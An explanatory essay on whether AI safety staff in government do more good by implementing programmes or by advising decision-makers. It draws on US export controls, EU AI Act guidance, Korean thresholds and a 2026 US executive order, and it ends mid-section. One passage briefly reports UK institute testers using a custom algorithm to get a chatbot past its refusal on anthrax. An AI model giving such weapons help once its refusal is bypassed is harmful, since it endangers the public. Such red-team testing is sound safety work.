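# How AI safety staff in governments influence policy: implementing programmes or advising decision-makers

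## Who works on AI safety in government and the two ways they affect policy

AI safety staff in government are the employees, appointees and fellows whose work aims to reduce serious harm from advanced AI, regardless of their private beliefs or previous jobs. They test new models for dangerous abilities, write export rules for AI chips, draft standards and brief ministers. They affect policy in two main ways. Some decide the details of programmes that somebody else has ordered, while others advise the presidents, ministers and agency heads who choose which programmes to order. People who have thought hard about which of these does more good disagree, and some have held both views.

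80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people who want their work to address large global problems. Its career profile *AI policy in the US government* describes implementation as "often a bigger bottleneck" than good ideas. The profile also rates political appointees above civil servants, because appointees shape strategy "rather than just implementing existing rules". This ranking seems odd if implementation is what the system lacks. The White House chooses appointees, who usually leave with the president, while civil servants are career officials who stay on when the government changes. The profile advises most readers against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion to a senior post takes so long.

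Some of the conflict comes from how broadly 80,000 Hours uses the word "implementation". It means getting details right, handling politics between agencies and drafting language that holds up, whether the work is done by a member of Congress who works an idea into a bill or a regulator who turns it into enforceable rules. That covers nearly everything that happens after a think tank publishes a proposal, including much of what advisers do. The bottleneck claim therefore compares people inside government with people outside who have ideas, and it doesn't settle which government job to take. The total contribution of a workforce also differs from the contribution of each job in it, so a thousand civil servants could together matter more than ten appointees even if each civil servant matters less than each appointee.

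Job titles are a poor guide to whether someone implements programmes or advises decision-makers. An appointee who runs an agency spends much of the week implementing, while a civil servant who briefs a minister is advising. 80,000 Hours notes that decision-makers often defer to agency employees, so fairly junior people can make a big difference.

Implementing and advising differ in who holds the power to decide. A law, order or programme always leaves some choices to the officials who carry it out, such as definitions, thresholds, test methods and which violations to pursue first. These choices are called implementation discretion, and an official who makes one is implementing. An official who gives information, options or a recommendation to the person with the power to decide is advising. The distinction applies to each choice rather than to the person, since one official can easily do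 both in the same morning.

### One rule, from proposal to enforcement

Suppose a country is considering whether to require companies to test their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) before release. The country, the rule and its numbers are invented.

A small team in the science ministry might advise a minister by writing a four-page paper that sets out three options (a voluntary scheme, a duty on the largest developers, a duty on everyone), estimates the cost of each and recommends the middle one. The team can't impose anything, but it controls which options the minister sees, which risks the paper describes, and perhaps whether the paper arrives the week after an incident or the week before a budget.

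The minister likes the middle option and takes it to cabinet, where the finance minister, briefed by a different adviser, objects to the cost. The ministers, not their advisers, make the decision, and they agree to a duty on "the largest developers".

The drafters must then define "the largest developers". They use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the duty applies. Suppose four companies have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and fifteen have passed 10²⁵. Nobody in cabinet mentioned a number, yet choosing the lower threshold would make the law cover nearly four times as many companies. If the drafters put the number in a bill for the minister and parliament to approve, they have formally given advice, though on a point that few of their readers will examine. If the bill instead tells a regulator to set the number, the regulator's staff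 are implementing policy when they set it.

Guidance is almost entirely the work of implementers. For example, Parliament might pass a law requiring companies to test new models before release, but leave open whether a retrained version of last year's model counts as new, whether a company may use its own testers, and whether release to two hundred business customers counts as release. The regulator's staff answer these questions in a document that most politicians will never read.

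Testing itself leaves room for judgement. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and someone has to decide how hard to push the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK's testing institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm against it. A team that stopped at the first refusal could report a different result for the same model, even under the same law and guidance.

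Finally, suppose a company releases its model two weeks before the tests are finished. The head of enforcement can send a letter, seek a fine or take no action, which is again implementation. If the company is big enough, though, the head of enforcement sends the case to the minister with a recommendation, which is advising. The test results also go up to decision-makers in the next four-page paper.

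Britain is now roughly at the early part of this sequence. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript of a hearing on 30 November 2026 at which Burnham, the Prime Minister, proposed four principles for AI: human control at every level, transparency about risks, independent verification, and a commitment to use AI for good. Under the third, independent experts would check whether developers manage their risks effectively, and might work inside the companies' laboratories. Burnham offered the principles to start an international conversation. If they ever become a rule, someone will have to decide who counts as independent, what access the experts get and what "effectively" means.

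### Cases near the line

The most common hard case is a civil servant who drafts a recommendation for a minister to sign. Under the definition above, this is advice, because the minister could reject it. The case is less clear if the minister signs forty such papers a week and reads only six. The minister still has the power to decide, but the civil servant's words in the other thirty-four papers become policy about as reliably as a regulator's guidance does. Advice is still the right label, but the definition doesn't measure how much influence the civil servant has.

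Technical staff regularly both implement programmes and advise decision-makers. Geoffrey Irving, who was research director and then chief scientist at the UK institute, describes the job in *Reflections on AISI* as a mixture of technical research and policy discussions. Within days of arriving, Irving was helping to word the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies, to make sure the technical details were right. This was advice, because the companies and governments involved had to agree to the text, but it was much closer to drafting guidance than to advising a president in private. Irving also reports many cases in which technical research informed key policy choices, mostly behind the scenes. Irving is an insider who is fond of the institute, and outsiders cannot check this account.

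Dean Ball worked in the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan, its July 2025 strategy for AI, and later discussed it in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. The plan was the president's to issue, so its drafters, by contrast, were advisers. But their advice also set out tasks for others to implement. The Washington think tank IFP sorted the tasks that the plan and a Commerce Department announcement gave to the US testing center into four large workstreams, while noting that the plan recommends actions and does not legally bind agencies.

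Whole organisations can also advise decision-makers alongside their usual work. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute, which mainly tests models, wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing how uncertain this was. Burnham read the passage aloud the next day and told the committee that the intervention had come from the institute, talks with AI companies and conversations with other leaders, according to the transcript in Byrne.

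### Where they work

In Washington, the advisers are concentrated in the Executive Office of the President. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on AI, among other subjects. The National Security Council coordinates security policy across agencies. The Office of Management and Budget oversees agencies' budgets and regulations and has done much to shape how the government buys and uses AI, so its staff do more than advise. The 80,000 Hours guide *The US AI policy landscape* rates the Executive Office highly for its power to set the agenda, propose budgets, conduct foreign policy and move fast in a crisis. Since October 2026 there has also been a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI), headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports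 that Clayton now runs the White House's AI portfolio. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

The US AI testing center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists mostly implementation tasks that don't compel anyone: voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks, voluntary standards, and assessments of foreign models. The list also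 includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, an example of how officials in safety jobs work to the government's aims as well as their own.

The center is small and has lately had no permanent director. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP puts the figure nearer $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, and a bill that cleared a House committee in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient, then offered and withdrew an amendment for $100 million. IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to do everything the government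 has asked of it, or $26 million for a stripped-down version.

Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers the export controls on AI chips. Its officials work out which chips and buyers a rule covers and handle the licences. This is implementation work, and the controls are legally binding, unlike the testing center's voluntary agreements.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. It tests leading models before and after release, pays for outside research and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. At October 2026 exchange rates, its £66 million is roughly $89 million. The American center's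 $10 million is about one-ninth of that, or one-sixth on IFP's more generous count. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at about one-eighth. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the UK government promised the institute a further £120 million in October, so the gap is likely to grow.

The Prime Minister's office has an Adviser on AI. Jade Leung held that post and was also chief technology officer at UK AISI. She was due to step back from both roles at the end of September 2026, with a successor to follow, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

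The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than a national government, but it matters here because it enforces binding duties. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give it documentation, and those whose models carry "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a real example of the kind of compute threshold the invented drafters had to pick.

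### What "more effective" has to mean

Somebody who calls one route more effective could mean any of four things, and they come apart.

A person's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the next candidate had taken the job instead. White House posts are among the hardest to get, so the runner-up was probably competent too, which reduces the effect. But 80,000 Hours warns that most colleagues in government do not put AI safety first, so the runner-up may well have worked on something else.

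Influence also varies in size, since one person's presence may change a whole law or only one paragraph of guidance. How long the change lasts is a separate question. A new government can cancel a large change within a week, while a test method may stay in use for years because nobody bothers to replace it.

The change also has to reduce harm. 80,000 Hours gives an example from outside AI. Congress passed major laws against the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. The people who got those laws passed may have had a real, large and lasting effect and still missed most of the problem.

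A rough formula shows how the measures interact. Let *p* be the chance that the person's presence changes the outcome, *s* the share of the rule that changes, *T* the number of years the change lasts and *h* the harm that the whole rule prevents in a year. The expected benefit is then

*E = p × s × T × h*.

Suppose the invented testing duty from earlier prevents 10 units of harm a year and lasts three years. An adviser has a 5% chance of getting the whole duty adopted when it would otherwise have failed, so *E* = 0.05 × 1 × 3 × 10 = 1.5. Once such a duty is in force, an implementer has a 60% chance of improving its test methods, which account for a tenth of its value, so *E* = 0.6 × 0.1 × 3 × 10 = 1.8. The totals are close because the implementer is twelve times more likely to change something, but the adviser's change is ten times bigger. If the adviser's chance were 7%, the adviser would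 come out ahead, at 2.1 to 1.8, and nobody can estimate the chance of persuading a cabinet to within two percentage points.

How long the effect lasts can outweigh both. If the implementer's successor rewrites the tests after a year, the 1.8 falls to 0.6. If testing institutes in other countries copy the method and keep using it for nine years, with the same benefit each year, the 1.8 rises to 5.4.

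Whether *h* is positive or negative matters more than any of this. One harm 80,000 Hours lists is giving the false impression that someone is managing the risks. *h* could be negative if companies release a model sooner because it passed a weak test. A rule that lasts longer and reaches further would then do more damage.

The formula also treats the two people as if they worked on separate problems, but the value of either job depends on who is already doing the other. The implementer's 1.8 depends on a testing duty already being in force, because without one the implementer has nothing to improve. The adviser's 1.5 depends on competent people running the tests afterwards, because the adviser achieves very little if nobody can run them.

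## The case for working through implementation

The drafters of the hypothetical testing duty chose a number that determined whether it covered four companies or fifteen. The case for an implementing job is that choices like this determine how much harm a programme prevents, and that people in those jobs can make them even when senior officials don't respond to them.

Michael Lipsky made the classic version of the argument in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a book about teachers, police officers, welfare caseworkers and others who deal directly with the public. A caseworker has too little time for all the applicants, is told both to help people and to limit spending, and works without a supervisor in the room. So the caseworker develops shortcuts, such as which applicants to question closely and which to approve with few questions. Lipsky argued that these routines add up to the actual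 policy, because they are the only form of it that applicants experience.

People who test AI models work under some of the same conditions. They have limited time with each model and a vague instruction to look for dangerous abilities, and few of their superiors could tell a thorough test from a lazy one. But Lipsky's caseworkers mostly dealt with poor people who had nowhere else to go, while AI testers deal with a handful of very rich companies that have lawyers and can contact ministers directly. Lipsky's theory is good evidence that discretion exists in jobs like these, but weaker evidence that nobody will interfere with it.

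In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan asked why politicians leave officials so much discretion. They treated the detail of a law as a choice legislators make. A detailed law takes time and expertise to write, but a vague one lets the agency do things legislators would dislike. Using length as a rough measure of detail, they compared laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, across American states, and labour laws across parliamentary democracies. State legislatures tended to write longer laws when they were at odds with the executive and had the staff and skill to do so.

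This finding only partly supports working in implementation. Few legislators understand AI well, so they will probably leave many decisions to agencies. But they also delegate more when they expect the agency to choose as they would have, and in that case the official who makes the decision has little effect on the outcome. An implementer probably does the most good under a minister who wants to reduce the risk but doesn't know how, because the official can then supply the missing knowledge without secretly pursuing goals the minister rejects.

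### Seventy approvals

*Implementation* (1973), by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, studies a failed programme. In 1966 a US federal agency promised about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, hoping to create some 3,000 jobs for unemployed residents. Three years later it had spent about $3 million. Hardly anyone had opposed the programme, but it needed many people to agree, one after another, and Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 such agreements.

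If each approval has probability *p* and they are all independent, a programme that needs *n* of them succeeds with probability

*P = pⁿ*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 70, *P* is 0.028, or about 3%. Raising *p* to 0.99 raises *P* to 0.49, or about half. On these assumptions, even a programme that nearly everyone likes will usually fail, but a small improvement at every step makes it about eighteen times more likely to succeed.

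Elinor Bowen replied in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) that real approvals affect one another and can be sought more than once. People who are refused come back with a better offer. They bundle several approvals into one negotiation, and early agreement makes later agreement more likely because nobody wants to be the last holdout. This makes success much more likely. If the programme's staff can go back once to every official who refuses, with the same 95% chance the second time, each approval has a 99.75% chance and all 70 come through about 84% of the time. If staff instead bundle the 70 into ten packages, each with a 95% chance and no second try, the programme succeeds about 60% of the time.

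Bowen's correction makes the Oakland arithmetic less pessimistic, but it arguably makes implementers more important, because somebody has to retry failed approvals and bundle approvals together. An official who makes a single approval certain raises the original 2.8% chance of success only to 2.9%, whereas someone who stays with the programme from start to finish and lifts every approval from 95% to 99% raises it to 49%. In theory, then, the person who runs the programme can do more to help it succeed than a specialist who controls one approval, though the specialist can still stop it by refusing.

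Going back to seek a refused approval again also takes time. If a programme needs 70 approvals and each has a 95% chance of being granted, staff should expect an average of 3.5 refusals in the first round. If each refusal takes two weeks to resolve, and they come one at a time, the programme loses seven weeks. That is most of the 60 days that President Trump gave several agencies in June 2026 to build a testing scheme for frontier models.

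### Defining a "covered frontier model"

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government early access to "covered frontier models" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order leaves the definition of that term to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-making. They had to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. They also had to consult several others, including NIST, which houses the US AI testing center.

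Even who decides is open to interpretation. Under the order, the agencies are to "determine the threshold", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult a list of people that doesn't include NIST. The determination could mean setting the threshold or ruling on whether a particular model has crossed it. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the NSA rules on particular systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that nobody outside can then catch a mistake. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) describes the agencies as setting the threshold and the director as deciding when to share assessments with developers. The lawyers and officials who settle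 what the order means in practice will be choosing who holds the power.

The order provides for government access up to 30 days before the company plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public does. News reports usually describe this as up to 30 days before release. If a company gave its partners four weeks with a model, the government could have it for about eight weeks before the public launch.

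The agencies finished the framework on time. A White House official announced its completion on 3 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The threshold is classified, and the government has also withheld the framework, which is not. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know. The legal group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly",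 according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

Somebody in government has decided which models count, but the public doesn't know what they decided. NSA staff who assess dangerous hacking abilities are AI safety staff, whatever they call themselves, and some of them probably helped make that decision. The testing center's staff may have contributed through NIST. No public document shows what either group proposed or whether anyone took the advice. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) confirms only that the NSA has a key role in the programme, and the official didn't say which companies were taking part.

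Delegation doesn't have to produce this kind of secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a series of presidential orders on AI and cybersecurity. President Biden's order of October 2023, since revoked, also left the Commerce Department to define which models it covered, but it set a public interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations that anyone could dispute.

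Trump has also asked for an even broader definition. In September 2026 he ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days, until about the end of November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition could matter more than the name, which got the attention. If other rules come to rely on the definition, a clause about whether ordinary statistical software counts could decide whether those rules apply to a few dozen companies or to most of the economy.

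### Thresholds that companies can design around

The American chip controls of October 2022 are a well-documented case in which a technical detail determined a policy's effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Its rule covered only chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which matters because companies train large models on thousands of linked chips.

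Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which has the same score but links that run at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later modified its next chip, the H100, in the same way. The H100 scores about 15,800, over three times the limit, and its links run at 900 gigabytes per second. The modified version, the H800, kept the processing power but cut the link speed to 400. The A800 and H800 were legal to export because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions.

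The Bureau closed the gap in October 2023 by removing link speed from the criteria. Under the new rule, any data-center chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some lower-scoring chips with high processing power per unit of area. But Chinese companies had already had a year to buy chips that the old rule allowed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia meanwhile designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the new rule's lower threshold of 2,400.

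Probably no president or cabinet secretary had a view on whether the link-speed threshold should be 600 gigabytes per second. The Bureau issued the rule after consulting other departments, and the published text doesn't show who proposed the figure or the requirement that a chip meet both conditions. People close to the AI safety world held relevant posts. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group that studied AI chips. Jason Matheny, who founded that group, worked at the White House until mid-2022. Their presence makes it plausible that people worried about advanced AI influenced the controls as a whole, but it doesn't connect either of them to the link-speed condition.

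The episode is strong evidence that details matter, but mixed evidence about the value of implementers, because implementers chose the measure that failed. An official who had asked what Nvidia would build next might have saved a year, which is a good argument for putting technically skilled people in the job. But a confident official who chooses the wrong measure can undo much of what senior decision-makers thought they had decided.

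South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Parliament left the amount to a presidential decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafted the decree, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and added conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵, a tenth as much. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU threshold, and very few of them were plausibly above the Korean one. No Korean developer had trained a model above the Korean threshold when the law took effect, so at first the safety duty could apply only to foreign companies, and possibly to none.

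Legislators who voted for a safety duty may not have expected it to start out this narrow. But the ministry's drafters were formally advising, like the drafters of the invented bill, because a Korean presidential decree needs the approval of the cabinet and the president. The ministry consulted outside specialists, and South Korea has had an AI safety institute, inside a state-funded research institute, since November 2024. The decree doesn't show whether the safety institute's staff argued for 10²⁶, argued for a lower threshold, or had no say.

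### Test methods and guidance

A threshold based on what a model can do, like the one in Trump's order, depends on how testers measure it. Suppose a model counts as covered if it can break into a certain practice network, and it succeeds on 20% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt has a 20% chance of seeing a success, while a tester who allows ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The number of attempts can therefore determine whether the company hears from the government. Testers make many such choices, including which tools to give the model, how long to let it run and whether to remove its safeguards first.

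Under the order, the hacking tests are classified, so outsiders can't check any of this work. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that government-funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards, though it acknowledged that this would add time and cost. NIST is working more openly on a different part of testing. Its AI Technology Evaluation platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Whoever selects the areas and the data will decide which weaknesses the grades can reveal. The public knows which agency is responsible for the platform, but not what any particular employee contributed. The testing center had also been publishing its own results before June 2026, when it was ordered to stop, according to press reports that worried Senator Budd's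 office.

Implementers' discretion is more visible when they write guidance, and the EU has the best example. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model depends on phrases like "significant generality" that engineers cannot measure. On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the Act's duties on providers of these models began, the European Commission published guidelines prepared by its AI Office. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft the Commission put out for consultation in April used 10²². The AI Office raised the threshold tenfold in three months without any change to the law.

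The guidelines also specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider with its own legal duties. Thousands of businesses retrain existing models on their own data, and a broad reading would have made all of them providers. The AI Office decided that a business becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the original needed 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a business that retrains it with 2.1 × 10²⁵ has provider duties, but one that uses 1 × 10²⁵ does not, even though that amount equals the Act's own threshold for systemic risk. If the business doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications reached this level at the time.

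One third is a convenient fraction, but the Act doesn't require it. A tenth would have covered the first business too. AI safety staff were clearly involved in the organisational sense, since the AI Office has an AI safety unit whose job includes assessing systemic risk. However, the Commission as a whole adopted the guidelines, which don't credit particular officials, so the record shows which office did the work but not who argued for a third.

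American agencies also issue guidance on AI, but without a comparable law behind it. In October 2026 the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, NIST's testing center, CISA and others published advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents, according to the NSA (2026). Organisations are free to ignore it. Such advice can still become usual practice if insurers or large customers start asking whether companies follow it, but that takes time and may not happen.

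### Hiring and enforcement

Choosing staff is an implementation decision that shapes all the later ones. The clearest example is in Britain, where Ian Hogarth chaired the taskforce that became UK AISI. Hogarth reported in September 2023 that the responsible department had employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived that summer. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff. Ministers decided to create the body, but people like Hogarth decided to fill it with researchers who could test models themselves, and most of the institute's later influence depends on that decision. This is one of the few cases where a public document connects a named person working on AI safety with an implementation choice, though the account is Hogarth's own.

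The American order shows that an instruction to hire can be a long way from producing an employee. Trump gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand cybersecurity hiring through the Tech Force, a recruitment programme launched in December 2025. When he signed the order, the Tech Force had brought in ten people in total, according to Washington Technology. Whether the order produces useful testers now depends on salaries, security clearances and the patience of whoever runs the recruitment. These are the kind of implementation problems Pressman and Wildavsky studied, and a competent administrator with no views about AI could do a lot of good by working on them.

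Officials who enforce the law decide which breaches matter. In the same order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Prosecutors still choose which suspects to pursue and how much effort to spend on showing that AI was involved. Few of them are AI safety staff, but investigators who understand the models may well influence which cases prosecutors think they can win.

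In Europe, the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to judge enforcement by its penalties. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took two years to impose a fine in its first formal case, opened against X in December 2023. For now, the AI Office's influence lies mostly in choosing which companies to ask for documents, how hard to press for missing ones and whether to accept a promise to improve. Those choices are rarely made public, so an absence of fines wouldn't show whether the office was being lenient or getting companies to comply in private. South Korea's ministry, by contrast, publicly announced that it would hold off on fines for at least a year.

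Officials can also change a programme by using a different power alongside it. Section 3 of Trump's order bars interpreting it as authorising compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. A broad launch followed after the administration approved it in July. The article concludes that the scheme is no longer voluntary in practice.

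The Center is a liberal think tank and a fierce critic of Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The events it describes still illustrate the argument for implementation well, because a company that read only the order would have badly misjudged what the government could do to it. But they are weak evidence that junior staff have this kind of influence. Senior leaders can also do the work of implementation when they are paying attention. Taking a leading company's main product off the market is the kind of decision that goes to them, and the article doesn't show that anyone below the political level made it.

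### What superiors and courts can take back

The obvious objection is that others can overturn implementers' decisions. A superior can overrule the threshold, rewrite the guidance, or cancel the programme, and courts can strike down whatever goes beyond the law. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft of Trump's order asked for 90 days of early access to new models, while the final text asked for a month. The chip controls are a harsher example, because years of careful work on which chips to restrict counted for little once the president wanted a different result. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. By July, after Nvidia's chief executive had met Trump, the administration was promising to grant the licences.

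Courts have become a bigger threat to American regulators since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI now runs a greater risk of losing in court. The American cases here are mostly protected from such challenges, because Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary court review and Trump's order expressly creates no right to sue over it. European companies have more room to challenge regulators, because the AI Office's guidelines aren't binding and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the AI Act means, though a ruling may take years.

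The usual reply to the objection is that superiors don't have time to review everything. A testing scheme might easily involve 300 separate choices, and a minister who gave each one ten minutes would spend 50 hours on it. Superiors instead look at the few choices that reach them and let the rest stand, so they overrule very little even though they could overrule everything. The drafting of Trump's order fits this pattern. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, that the cut from 90 days to 30 was a minor win for the technology industry and that the order otherwise seemed much the same as before. The dispute at the top was over the number of days, which everyone could understand, while government agencies still got to set the more important number, the standard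 for which models count.

The reply is weaker in AI than in a welfare office, though. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz pointed out in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that politicians don't need to inspect everything if the people affected will complain, and AI companies are very good at complaining. Three of them saw the draft framework before almost anyone else outside government, and the H20 reversal shows how much one company's complaint can achieve. An official who sets a threshold low enough to catch a new group of large developers should expect a call from the minister's office within days. But if the same official decided that testers must try ten times before reporting that a model failed, quite possibly nobody above them would ask about it.

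## The case for advising senior decision-makers

A tester can choose to try ten times before reporting a failure only because somebody more senior decided there would be tests. Until 2023 no government had an agreement with the leading AI companies to examine their models before release, so even a brilliant test method could not have been used on unreleased models. A prime minister and a few people around him changed that within months. The case for an advising job is that very few people decide whether to regulate a technology, create an institute or hold a summit. They are busy, most of them aren't technical, and they depend on whoever they trust to explain the subject.

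Few people are in the room when senior officials discuss AI, and the one who knows the subject may well be the best expert available, Dean Ball said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). According to *The US AI policy landscape*, about 2,000 people work in the Executive Office of the President and help oversee an executive branch of about three million, or roughly 1,500 people for each member of staff. Few of those staff know much about AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, where Ball worked, had 25 or 30 people when he left in August 2025, he told Statecraft. After Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganised the National Security Council in May 2025, anything vaguely related to AI went to Ball by default.

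The guide also describes White House offices as too far from the daily work of government to see much of how agencies carry out policies. Most have small budgets and little formal power, so they have to persuade agencies they don't run. Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that most of these offices have "no shalls at their disposal, only shoulds". Even when the president agrees with an adviser, an agency such as the Commerce Department may not act.

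### How advisers influence a decision

An adviser's most basic power is to choose what to bring to the leader's attention. Ball recalled having 20 or 30 minutes to think about each question on the first day, closer to ten by the second week, and five, with luck, by the end of the first month. Presidents presumably have less. A risk that nobody raises in that time won't be considered in the decision. Rank matters less than one might expect. Ball found that below the top level nobody cared about titles and people wanted whoever could say something useful immediately, though he had assumed he would need a promotion to be effective.

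Advisers also write the options that decision-makers choose from. British officials send ministers a "submission", a paper that ends in a recommendation. Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* describes drafts that go around a department for months while officials argue in the comments. The drafts then reach the minister so late that he or she must either accept a delay or be "bounced into the pre-cooked recommendation". Henry Kissinger described a cruder way to steer the choice in *White House Years* (1979), in which officials offer the president nuclear war, present policy or surrender.

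An assumption can have the same effect but is harder to notice. Suppose a testing institute would cost £20 million a year. If officials assume in their submission that companies will release four frontier models a year, each test costs £5 million and the institute looks extravagant. If they assume forty, each test costs £500,000. The minister may argue about the price of a test without learning that it depends on the officials' guess about the number of models.

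Whoever writes the final text also gets to settle disagreements about it. Ball "held the pen" for the AI Action Plan, so when two agencies wanted incompatible changes, he usually decided between them without needing formal authority over either agency.

This matters most in a crisis, when there is no time to find new people. *The US AI policy landscape* points out that President Bush signed an order freezing terrorist assets 12 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about a month later. A security clearance alone can take more than a year. A president who wants an AI expert in the second week of an emergency will therefore use one who already works in government, or call someone they already know. The guide also cites Covid-19, when biosecurity specialists very quickly became trusted advisers.

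The same pressure makes it hard to develop ideas in the White House. Ball concluded that people have to arrive with theirs already developed, and said that most of the research behind the Action Plan predated his job. If that is typical, much of an adviser's value comes from years of work elsewhere, and the job is mainly a chance to apply that work.

### What a 95% acceptance rate can mean

A British civil servant with decades of experience in several departments has estimated that ministers agree with their officials' recommendations more than 95% of the time. The figure is an impression from one career rather than a count, and it comes from an online essay written to persuade people to join the civil service instead of campaigning from outside. If ministers do follow recommendations that often, officials seem to be making most of the government's decisions.

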